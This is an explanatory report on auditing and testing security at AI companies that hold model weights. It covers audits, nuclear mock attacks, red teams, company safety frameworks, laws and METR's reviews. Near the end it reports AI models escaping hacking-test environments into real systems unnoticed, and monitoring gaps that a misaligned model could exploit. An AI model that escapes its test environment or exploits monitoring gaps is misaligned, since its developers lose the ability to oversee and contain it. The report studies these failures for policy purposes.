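Two general-purpose security audits are much more common. For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines a company's controls against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers how well they operated over a period, usually three months to a year. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. To get a certificate, a company assesses its own risks, chooses controls and shows an outside auditor that it manages them systematically. The certificate lasts three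 years, with shorter checks each year.

Both audits are useful evidence of orderly administration, such as closing the accounts of people who leave. But the company decides which parts of its business they cover, so a certificate for its offices may not extend to the machines that hold the weights. Neither is designed around a particular class of attacker or requires the auditor to try to steal anything.

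Auditors usually check only a sample of records. Suppose 5 per cent of departing employees kept their accounts by mistake, and an auditor looks at 25 departures. The chance that the auditor finds no open accounts is 0.95^25, or about 28 per cent. A clean sample is therefore weak evidence that every account was closed, and a single open account could be enough for a thief.

A company that is not ready for an audit can start with a self-assessment. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) offers one that suggests controls based on a user's answers. RAND, its publisher, says the tool does not replace a compliance framework.

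### How audits have gone wrong

Other industries have relied on security audits for years, with mixed results. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares American security regimes for nuclear plants, chemical sites, the electricity grid, health records, payment cards and government contractors.

Businesses that handle card payments follow a standard set by an industry council, and some prove their compliance partly through automated network scans. Independent researchers Sazzadur Rahaman and colleagues found that some scanners did not reliably detect known flaws, so businesses with serious weaknesses received certificates. They tested six scanners on an imitation online shop they had built, to which they could add 35 known flaws, and none fully followed the council's scanning rules.

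An AI company could test its auditors in the same way. Suppose it secretly plants 20 harmless faults and the auditors find 12 of them, or 60 per cent. If they also find 30 real faults, there are probably about 50 in total, of which about 20 are still undiscovered. This estimate assumes real faults are as easy to find as planted ones. It will be too low if the real ones are better hidden.

Oversight of health records shows what happens when a regulator has too few staff. Mitch and colleagues report that the number of federal investigators fell by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023, and was as low as 60 at one point, while incidents and complaints rose sharply. The rules cover more than a million organisations, or over 16,000 for each of those 60 investigators. The health department's inspector general found in 2024 that the audits were too narrow to assess how well organisations protected electronic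 records.

Cloud companies need an authorisation to sell to federal agencies, but delays in granting it led some agencies to use unauthorised services. The Department of Homeland Security had not reviewed or updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical sites in more than a decade, and some sites found it no longer relevant. The department's legal power to enforce the rules for these sites expired in 2023.

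Self-assessment has worked poorly. The Pentagon at first let contractors declare that they met its cybersecurity rules. When auditors checked a sample in 2019, they found contractors without multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Many contractors now need an independent assessment. Health regulators also found widespread violations when they began auditing organisations that had assessed themselves.

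Only some of these problems are likely to recur in AI. A handful of companies hold the most dangerous models, so a regulator would not need to inspect a million organisations. It might still struggle to hire enough people who understand both AI chips and espionage, and a shortage could cause delays like those cloud companies faced. Outdated guidance is a bigger danger in AI than in chemicals, because the equipment and the attackers change much faster.

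Mitch and colleagues found that auditors often advise organisations on how to close gaps, and they consider this a strength. It also creates a conflict of interest, because an auditor who helped design a control has a reason to find that it works. A company can avoid this by having different people give the advice and make the final assessment.

Mitch and colleagues could not draw firm conclusions about which regime gives the best security because organisations publish little about how well their security performs. They also warn that some features of each regime may be political compromises. Their evidence is therefore more useful for spotting weak audits than for choosing a regime to copy.

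### Who may approve the building?

American intelligence agencies may handle their most sensitive information only in rooms that an official has accredited. The US Intelligence Community's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), known as ICD 705, gives the head of each agency the power to accredit rooms, which the head can delegate to one named official. The head can also waive the building rules and can delegate that power too, but not to the official who accredits rooms. An accrediting official who wants to approve a substandard room must therefore request a waiver in writing from someone else and explain why the mission requires it.

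Under the Intelligence Community's *Standards for the Accreditation and Reciprocal Use of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2016), the accrediting official or a deputy inspects the room before approving it and reviews the construction security plan, operating procedures and emergency plans. A specialist verifies that the room is protected against leaking electronic signals, and the official can also order a search for hidden listening devices. The letter of accreditation states how staff may store material, whether they may hold sensitive conversations in the room, and any rules the room does not yet meet.

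According to the Society of American Military Engineers (SAME, 2024), the specialist in leaked signals is a government employee who also reviews the design and has the final say on what protection the facility needs. A private company has no such official, so it would have to hire an equivalent expert or ask the government to lend one.

Officials must re-evaluate each accredited room at least every five years, at an interval that depends on the threat, any alterations and the room's past record. A room needs a new accreditation under current rules after major alterations or a change in the threat or the sensitivity of the work. An AI company that installs new racks every few months would need to define which changes count as major, or it could be seeking approval almost constantly.

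*SL5 Standard for AI Security* borrows the intelligence agencies' building rules but makes the company's own chief security officer or site security manager the accrediting authority. The company therefore doesn't have to wait for a government that may lack the staff or legal power to help. But the SL5 Task Force lists as an open question whether self-accreditation gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

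Intelligence agencies already accredit their own rooms, but they have no product to launch and would suffer directly from losing their secrets. For an AI company, a delayed opening costs money immediately, while a theft of weights could do most of its harm to people outside the company. A site security manager who accredits the site would also be judging their own work, as the contractors at Y-12 did.

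A company could reduce the conflict by dividing responsibilities as the agencies do. The site manager would run the protection, a security chief who is not responsible for the launch date would accredit it, and a committee of the board would decide on any waivers. Outsiders would still have to trust the company's claim that these people were independent. No customer or government has to accept a company's accreditation of its own site, whereas other agencies must accept an agency's accreditation of a room that has no waivers.

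### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

American nuclear power plants have one of the longest public records of performance testing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stages mock armed attacks at each plant every three years. The attackers try to reach and "destroy" a target set, which is the smallest combination of equipment whose loss would probably badly damage the reactor core or expose spent fuel. Their strength and tactics match the threat that plants are legally required to withstand, so passing is little evidence that a plant could stop a stronger attack.

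A 2026 background paper by NRC staff describes how a mock attack on a nuclear plant is prepared and run. Inspectors spend a week touring the site, studying its defence plan and working through attacks in tabletop exercises. With help from military special operations advisers, they write scenarios aimed at the site's weak points. The mock attackers then have two weeks to rehearse, while the plant prepares for the exercise and can object to anything it considers unrealistic. In the final week, attackers with blank-firing weapons and laser equipment face one group of guards, while another group continues to protect the plant.

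In 2025, inspectors completed 33 exercises at 17 power plants and one factory that handles highly enriched uranium, according to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*.

| Result | What it means | Exercises in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The guards protected the target set | 30 |
| Marginal | The attackers destroyed part of the target set, but not all of it | 1 |
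| Ineffective | The attackers destroyed or disabled the whole target set | 2 |
| Indeterminate | Something went wrong with the exercise, so nobody could judge the result | 0 |

Another three exercises did not take place, two because of bad weather and one because of a government shutdown. Eight exercises were ineffective between 2018 and 2025, with no more than two in any year. The NRC rated all eight as "green", the lowest of its four levels of significance. It does not publish the details, which could help a real attacker, so outsiders cannot judge whether a simulated loss of the whole target set deserved that rating.

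Ordinary inspections found most of their problems in computer security. In 2025 inspectors recorded 41 findings in 26 cybersecurity inspections at power plants, but only three in 53 inspections of access control, which covers who can get in. The NRC expects the number of cybersecurity findings to fall as plants gain experience. An AI company that judged a site only by its fences and guards could miss weaknesses in its computer security.

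A fall in findings can also mean that inspectors are checking less. The NRC recorded 48 per cent fewer findings across all its security inspections in 2025 than in 2024, although it carried out only 10 per cent fewer inspections. It attributes much of the fall to fewer problems in areas such as cybersecurity and access control, but it also cites a change in its approach to inspection. In June 2025 it told inspectors to check only the minimum number of samples unless a plant performed badly.

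Between inspections, plants report how much of the time their intrusion detection systems are working, and inspectors check the figures. An AI company could report the same figure for its network monitors to an outside assessor every quarter. The figure would be easy to collect and would show long breakdowns that a test every three years could miss.

### What happens when guards know the date?

Earlier mock attacks had much less reassuring results. By 1998 the NRC, which then tested plants about once every eight years, had tested 57 of the 68 operating plants. Attackers reached their goal at 27 of the 57, or 47 per cent, according to *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001* by Edwin Lyman (2026), who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. Lyman adds that owners had strengthened their defences before the tests.

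In 2003 the GAO, Congress's auditor, criticised the NRC's security tests at nuclear plants. According to EHS Today, the GAO found that plants used more guards during exercises than on a normal day, the mock attackers had no training in terrorist tactics, and some weapons were rubber guns. The NRC redesigned the programme in 2004, and performance has improved since. Lyman estimates that about 5 to 10 per cent of plants still fail each year.

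Plants still know in advance when a test will take place. The NRC cites safety and logistics, including the need to coordinate two sets of guards. This is sensible, because guards who mistook a surprise exercise for an attack might shoot someone. But an announced test measures how well a site performs when it is ready. If Y-12 had known the date of its break-in, managers could have repaired the camera that had been broken for six months.

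An AI company could announce its armed exercises and keep its other tests secret. For example, a tester could ask a custodian to approve an improper transfer of dummy weights, or unplug a monitor and time how long it takes someone to notice. A few senior people would need to know about each test so that they could stop it if it caused real trouble.

Tests uncover problems even when the facility has advance notice. The NRC staff paper says that mock attacks continue to reveal weaknesses that do not readily show up in security plans. In some exercises, inspectors saw that guards needed to move differently and identify targets better to avoid shooting each other.

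### Should plants run their own tests?

In April 2026 the NRC's commissioners decided that plants should run their own mock attacks. Under the memo *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026), the NRC will finish its current three-year round of mock attacks in 2028 and then observe one exercise run by each plant. The NRC's staff had instead recommended that the agency keep running the exercises but give plants a larger part in writing the scenarios, according to *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (Nuclear News, 2026).

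Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff proposed cutting direct security inspection hours by about half, according to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026). President Trump had ordered the agency to reduce unnecessary burdens on the nuclear industry.

The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, had asked that plants run the tests. It wanted exercises to focus on credible threats and had argued that letting plants write the scenarios would use their expertise. The NRC says its revised process uses the plants' resources better and still lets the agency review and approve scenarios. In Safford's memo, the commissioners also told staff to describe results in terms of learning and correcting weaknesses, and to adjust oversight promptly if performance declines.

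Critics expect plants to make the tests easier. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) compares the new exercises to professional wrestling and argues that the conflict of interest violates Congress's instructions to the NRC. The existing system also has some conflict of interest, because industry bodies manage the mock attack teams. But NRC inspectors and military advisers supervise those teams, and the NRC writes the scenarios.

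The critics' concern is reasonable, since a plant that chooses the attack can steer it away from a known weakness without breaking any rule. This matters much more when outsiders use the result to decide whether a site is safe than when the aim is to train guards, which plants have done every year with their own exercises. AI companies could run frequent tests of their own and let an independent body choose the targets and attackers for a few additional tests.

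### Eight months inside a federal agency

Computer intrusions are easier than armed attacks to test without warning. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US government networks, uses red teams, testers who imitate real attackers. In 2023, one of these teams spent about eight months testing an unnamed federal agency, whose defenders did not know about the test when it began.

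The team got into one part of the network through an unpatched web server. It told its contacts at the agency about the flaw, but the agency took more than two weeks to install the available fix. The team could not reach the agency's Windows computers from that part of the network, so it got into them with a phishing message. It then found poorly protected administrator passwords, took full control of the Windows network and moved on to a partner organisation's systems.

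The defenders did not notice the test team for about five months. The team then revealed itself and spent the rest of the eight-month test helping the agency improve its detection. A one-week test would probably have missed much of this, because the team would have had little time to try another way in after the first one reached a dead end. Even eight months is short compared with the years that advanced groups often go unnoticed.

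In a long campaign, testers can also record more than a pass or a fail, including how long each step took, which alarms went off and whether anyone responded. At an AI facility, they could measure how much of a dummy weights file left the enclave before someone stopped the transfer. If 2 per cent got out, the company would know that its defences had worked, but slowly, and could try to speed them up.

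The CISA case is one assessment of one agency, so it cannot show how often such intrusions would succeed elsewhere. The agency's network was also connected to the internet, unlike the proposed SL5 network. The case's clearest lesson for an isolated site is that an intruder with limited access can take control of the whole network by finding passwords left in the wrong place.

### How many clean tests are enough?

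A run of clean tests, like a short record without thefts, is limited evidence that a facility is secure. If testers attack a facility 20 times and never get in, the company still cannot rule out a breach rate as high as 14 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, because a facility with that rate would have about a 5 per cent chance of stopping all 20 attacks (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05).

After n clean tests, the highest breach rate p that is still plausible satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05.

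| Tests without a breach | Highest breach rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Bringing the limit down to 5 per cent takes 59 tests without a breach. If one test results in a breach, the company needs 93 tests in total, with no other breach, to reach the same limit. In practice the company would fix the flaw, so the earlier tests would have been run on a slightly different system.

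A single site cannot run slow tests often enough to reach these numbers. At two mock attacks every three years, it would need about 88 years to complete 59. Running 59 eight-month red-team campaigns one after another would take 39 years. Regulators can pool results from many sites, but an industry average may hide one very weak facility.

Testing each layer separately requires fewer attempts than testing the whole facility at once. If a thief must get past three layers and each has withstood 20 tests, the upper limit on the thief's chance of success is 14 per cent for each layer and about 0.3 per cent (0.14 × 0.14 × 0.14) for all three. The confidence that all three limits are right falls from 95 per cent to about 86 per cent. The calculation also leaves out common-cause failures, so some tests should still attack the whole facility at once.

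The tests also need to be independent. Twenty attempts by one team using the same method are closer to one test than to 20, and they reveal little about whether the facility could withstand a bribed engineer or a tampered chip. The 14 per cent limit applies only to attackers like the testers. A company that hires ordinary penetration testers has learned little about how its defences would hold up against a state that can spend years on a single operation.

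### Testing with cheap AI attackers

AI models could make it affordable to test a facility's computer security many times. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network, which had no active defenders, in every completed run. The median cost was $168 per run, so 59 runs would cost about $10,000, far less than a long campaign by human experts.

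Fifty-nine runs of the same model would probably share the same blind spots, so they would not count as 59 independent tests. Testers would get better evidence by using models from several companies, varying the starting point, and adding human experts to look for what the models missed. They would also need to repeat the tests whenever a more capable model appeared, because a model released months later could break into a network that earlier models could not.

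Attackers benefit from the same prices. RAND's weakest class of attacker in 2024 was an amateur with up to $1,000. That would now pay for five such runs if the amateur could obtain a similar model without its safeguards. Amateurs may therefore be able to use attack routes that experts once considered too difficult for them. Any standard that bases protective measures on those older judgements, including RAND's own levels, needs regular revision.

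Testing with AI is also risky because it would put a skilled hacking system close to a company's most valuable files, and several companies' models have already escaped from test environments. Running most tests on an isolated copy of the facility's network that holds worthless weights would be safer. But a copy built from the official plans will not include unrecorded flaws, such as a forgotten cable that bypasses the cap on outgoing data, so people still have to inspect the real site.

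## What must AI companies do today, and who checks?

AI companies can run the inspections and tests described above, but few rules require them to. In late 2026, most of their obligations came from safety frameworks they had written themselves and from a few recent laws that mainly require companies to publish and follow such frameworks.

### Three frameworks and their thresholds

In a safety framework, a company names the dangerous capabilities it looks for in its models and the protections it will apply when it finds one. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version).

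| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trigger | A model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | "High" capability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement | A "critical capability level" in weapons, hacking, manipulation or AI research |
| Weight security | Keep or improve its existing "ASL-3" protections | Meet a "High" security standard | Roughly SL2 for weapons and hacking, SL3 or SL4 for AI research |
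| Staff access | Limited and temporary access to weights | Only the access each job needs | Depends on the RAND level |
| Outside check | A yearly review of procedures; review of risk reports in some cases | Third-party security audits among the listed controls | No fixed security audit |

Of the three companies, only Google DeepMind ties its thresholds directly to RAND's security levels. It recommends SL2 for a model that could help make a biological weapon, but SL2 makes no provision for insiders, so a model with that protection might still be exposed to a dishonest engineer.

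Anthropic first used AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections in May 2025, for the model Claude Opus 4 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). The measures included two-person approval for access to weights and an early version of the cap on outgoing data. Anthropic (2026) also described non-binding plans from October 2024 to give researchers tools that never touch the weights directly. An employee who did need the weights would have to use a hardware key, give a reason and get a colleague's approval, and the access would expire. The company planned to leave fake weight files on its network as bait and to sweep its offices for listening devices.

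Anthropic's policy has two higher thresholds that matter for weight security. A model would cross the first if it could replace the world-leading specialist a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. Perhaps a few hundred such specialists exist. A model would cross the second if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI had dramatically accelerated AI progress.

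Anthropic thinks the whole industry would probably need security roughly in line with SL4 at both thresholds, but it does not promise to reach SL4 itself. At the weapons threshold, it plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and apply them to more uses of its models. At the research threshold, it plans experimental security projects and much fuller records of its AI development. It also advises that, at the research threshold, no insider at any AI company, even the chief executive, should be able to get around the company's rules on how people use its models.

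### Promises that changed

The first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, was stricter. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. It still promises to delay if it has a clear lead in highly capable models, or strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures.

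The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that almost no meaningful commitments about model releases remain, because Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides what counts as one. Anthropic's reasoning about rivals is plausible, and OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. But if every company makes its security depend on what the others do, they could all settle for less protection than any of them thinks is right.

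In an earlier change, made in May 2025 shortly before it first applied ASL-3, Anthropic excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers that the security standard had to stop. Until then it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defined the newly excluded insiders, who are the employees best placed to steal a model, as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access.

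Anthropic reasoned that few employees could carry out such a theft, and that its concern about weapons involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought a widely shared way around a model's safeguards was more likely to lead to that than a stolen file. This ranking is reasonable, but it does not show that the danger from theft is small, since one thief could publish the weights for everyone. The exclusion limits what Anthropic promised, but its actual controls, such as two-person approval, give some protection against these insiders too.

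In May 2026, Anthropic also changed its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons from models that could "significantly help" dangerous groups to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that its models might significantly help such groups, but judged that they did not meet the new threshold.

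Other changes tightened the policy. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects most of Anthropic's board, has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewers. Since July Anthropic has had to disclose each redaction in the public versions of these reports. However, the same update reduced who must receive the full text from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people. Sharing the full text with fewer people helps protect sensitive information, but it also leaves fewer colleagues who could notice a misleading omission.

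### Security goals and missed dates

Anthropic publishes its detailed security targets in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap. One project was to build a small version of its research environment under extreme security, with isolated networks and physical protection to match. In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) moved the deadline for the first phase from May to September. It wrote that it had become sceptical after early discussions that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which powerful AI might arrive.

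By October Anthropic had built prototype environments, which it was using to measure how much isolation would slow its work. It had mostly left out the physical security controls. It now plans to put systems that run models into isolated environments "in the near future". This is the best public evidence on whether a leading company could adopt the kind of network the SL5 Task Force proposes, although Anthropic has not published figures for the lost productivity.

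A second Anthropic project addresses sabotage, where an intruder alters a model's weights instead of stealing them. The company built a prototype that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights. While building it, Anthropic began cryptographically signing all the text that its models exchange internally. The company has already found one rare, harmless fault through these signatures.

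Anthropic has two broader goals with later dates. By January 2027 it wants central records of all its critical AI development work, which AI systems would search for signs of misconduct by staff or other AI systems. By July 2027 it wants to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements. Since October, that list has included the physical security of its data centres. But Anthropic thinks AI might be able to automate large research teams as soon as early 2027. If that happens, the most sensitive models could exist several months before the improvements meant to protect them.

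These goals are not firm commitments. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) keeps the old versions, so outsiders can see when Anthropic moved a date or dropped a goal. The public versions omit details that might help an attacker, so it is hard to judge whether a completed goal was demanding.

### What the law requires

The European Union has the most specific rules on weights and insiders. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect the models and their physical infrastructure. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show they comply. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act leave companies more freedom.

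| | EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Encrypt unreleased weights, record where they are stored, and restrict and review access | Publish and follow a description of how the company secures unreleased weights | Much the same as California |
| Insiders | Background checks on people who could reach unreleased weights, and training to recognise insider threats | The description must cover tampering and transfers by people inside the company | Much the same as California |
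| Compulsory outside security audit | No; outside reviews are among the expected measures, but a company can use equivalents | No | No |
| In force | The Act's duties since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |

A company that signs the European code must set a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders. The company chooses the goal, so two signatories could comply with very different levels of protection. The code also exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public. Meta refused to sign, but it must still comply with the EU AI Act.

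SB 53's full duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with very large amounts of computing power. They can choose their own security practices but must follow the ones they publish. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 2 per cent of the reported cost of training GPT-4. Reputational damage may therefore deter a large company more than the fine.

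The law's reporting rule has a serious gap for stolen models. A company must report unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, if it results in death or injury. A spy who secretly copied a model would injure nobody at first, so the developer might not have to tell the state. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a broader definition that would count the theft of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident whether or not anyone was hurt.

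New York lawmakers amended the RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's law closely, but companies will have 72 hours to report an incident instead of the 15 days California allows. Neither state requires companies to hire an auditor to attack their defences or inspect their buildings.

Companies write their own rules under these laws, so it matters which document the law covers. Anthropic has a legally binding framework for SB 53 that is separate from its better-known policy. The campaigner Nathan Calvin criticised the framework as weaker than the policy and wrote that it contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company needed the flexibility, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. A state therefore cannot necessarily enforce everything in a company's best-known safety policy. Companies have good reason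 not to make every experimental goal a legal duty, since they would then publish fewer of them.

These state laws may not last in their present form. A leaked draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with Congress would have overridden significant parts of them.

### Guidance and pledges without penalties

The NIST draft on data-centre security, by Guo and Tomlinson, is voluntary for private companies. The draft, Special Publication 800-239, was open for public comment until 25 September 2026, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. It recommends that a person approve critical steps, such as putting a new model into use. It divides responsibility among the data centre's operator, its tenants and the model's owner, but focuses mostly on the operator.

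The legal alert predicts that the guidance will gain force over time. NIST's general catalogue of security controls also began as guidance, and federal contractors now have to apply parts of it. An AI company that sells to the government could eventually have to apply parts of this draft too. The draft currently covers only the computing environment, so it would give that company little guidance on vetting its engineers or securing its doors.

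The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is a political pledge. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The pledge has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The alerts could be the pledge's most useful part for secured facilities, because a company that learned how thieves attacked a competitor could check its own systems for the same weakness.

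### What METR was allowed to see

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has done the most detailed outside checks on AI companies. In early 2026 it ran a pilot exercise on the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where marked in the text, the companies withheld nothing from readers that was important to its conclusions. METR (2026) also reviewed an unredacted copy of an Anthropic report on sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6.

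In October 2026 METR reviewed a later report in which Anthropic argued that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

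METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders could already see some gaps. A passage quoted in rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that monitoring that examines activity after the fact still does not cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters. Either an insider or a misaligned model could exploit this gap.

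Withholding such examples can be justified, because a list of unmonitored systems would help a thief. But without them, an independent reader can reach a more favourable conclusion than someone who has seen all the evidence. This is a strong argument for giving at least one outsider full access and letting that outsider state publicly whether the withheld material matters, as METR did here.

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Otherwise, it requires a review only if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the redactions leave readers unable to assess the report's conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the "dramatic acceleration" test has already been met, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

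Cotra's view draws on another METR investigation inside Anthropic. METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the increase to AI's own contribution to research. Anthropic's threshold is also a doubling, but since July the policy has also required signs that progress will accelerate further. The dispute is therefore partly about definitions, but it could decide whether Anthropic needs an outside review when the trust has not asked for one.

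Under the policy's sensible selection rules, reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their income and reputation should not depend entirely on it or similar companies. They receive the report with only the redactions that the law or the company's legal rights require, and may publish criticism that does not reveal confidential details. In a separate yearly review, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether those procedures kept things safe.

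METR reviews arguments about the behaviour of AI models and the systems that monitor them. These reviews do not audit weight security, which would require testers to try to bribe a custodian or get a dummy file out of the building. METR has also red-teamed OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents, according to thezvi's *AI #192*. That is closer to a performance test, but it too covers only one part of a company's defences.

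### Access that Anthropic missed

Several incidents at Anthropic in 2026 involved people using a restricted model without taking its weights. In April, Bloomberg reported that members of a private online group had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had limited to selected partners because of its hacking skills. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, the group guessed the model's web address from the names of earlier models, using information from a breach at Mercor, which recruits people to give feedback on AI.

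Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. It said it had no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic reportedly 'lost control' of its most dangerous AI model*. The group reportedly behind the access said it acted out of curiosity, but a hostile state could have used the same route and kept it secret.

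Anthropic's August risk report, as described by The Next Web, contains a similar case, which may be the same one. A few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work. The route was open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic's own monitoring did not raise the alarm. The company learned of the problem from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. It found that nobody had taken weights or customer data.

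A larger gap on the same systems lasted about 11 months, from May 2025 to April 2026. During that time, the biological weapons filters did not run for about 50,000 people who gave feedback on Anthropic's models and had about 133 million exchanges with them. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the filters and the records that would have revealed the problem. Outside suppliers had vetted these people, but many of the suppliers could not have screened out even the less sophisticated dangerous users that Anthropic plans for.

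If one person in 1,000 is hostile, as in the earlier examples, a group of 50,000 would include about 50 hostile people. Carefully vetting a few dozen weight custodians does not reduce the risk from contractors who can use the same model without its safeguards.

Anthropic later had an AI model search the conversations for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts, nearly all from the company's own teams or from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring, provided the search flagged the worst conversations. Anthropic concluded that it was more likely than it had thought to have other unknown gaps, and raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low.

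AI models also got out of their test environments without their developer noticing. In July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models gained access to real computer systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to a misconfigured environment run by an outside company. The first case happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress. Anthropic began checking its test records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

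Disclosure between companies was valuable in these cases, since one company's announcement led another to find its own problem. The cases don't establish that Anthropic is less secure than its competitors, because it publishes more about its failures than most companies do, and a competitor with the same gaps might not have looked for them.

### How secure are the companies now?

No leading AI company is known to have published an outside audit that places it on RAND's scale, so estimates of current security levels depend on indirect evidence. *AI 2027*, a forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, put its fictional leading company at SL2 in early 2026, based on their judgement of what a fast-growing technology company would achieve.

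Anthropic's stated aims allow a rough estimate for one company:

- **SL3:** The ASL-3 standard excluded insiders with access to systems that process weights, so meeting it would not by itself show that Anthropic had reached SL3, which covers insiders.
- **SL4:** The 2025 standard covered state attackers only when they used broad, untargeted methods.
- **SL5:** In October 2026 Anthropic had only prototypes of the isolated network that the SL5 Task Force calls for.

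Anthropic's public promises therefore amount to more than SL2 but less than full SL3. Its actual protection could be stronger, since companies hide some controls from attackers, or weaker, if some controls do not work. In April 2026 Anthropic admitted errors in its security and monitoring during the development of Mythos Preview, and wrote that the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

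Less evidence is available for the other companies. Google DeepMind's recommended security levels are targets. OpenAI told Reuters that it keeps weights separate from the shared code repository that worried some of its employees, but no outsider has published a test of that separation. An independent assessment against RAND's new SL3 controls would give better evidence than any of these estimates.

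### Four ways to enforce a standard

Mitch and colleagues compare four ways to improve security at AI companies in the United States. Their ratings are expert judgements based on interviews and on other industries.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorisation to sell to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
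| Certification run by industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Light |
| Voluntary collaboration with government | Low | Low | Light |

For the first, Congress would pass a law and create an institute within the Commerce Department. Companies would register high-risk models, submit security plans and accept inspections and government penetration tests. The institute could fine a company or suspend its operations. The best argument for this is that a theft could mostly harm people outside the company, who have no say in its security budget. A law would also bind every developer of high-risk models in the country, so none could excuse weak protection by pointing to a domestic rival. Anthropic itself thinks third-party oversight of all relevant developers is probably the best way to carry out its recommendations.

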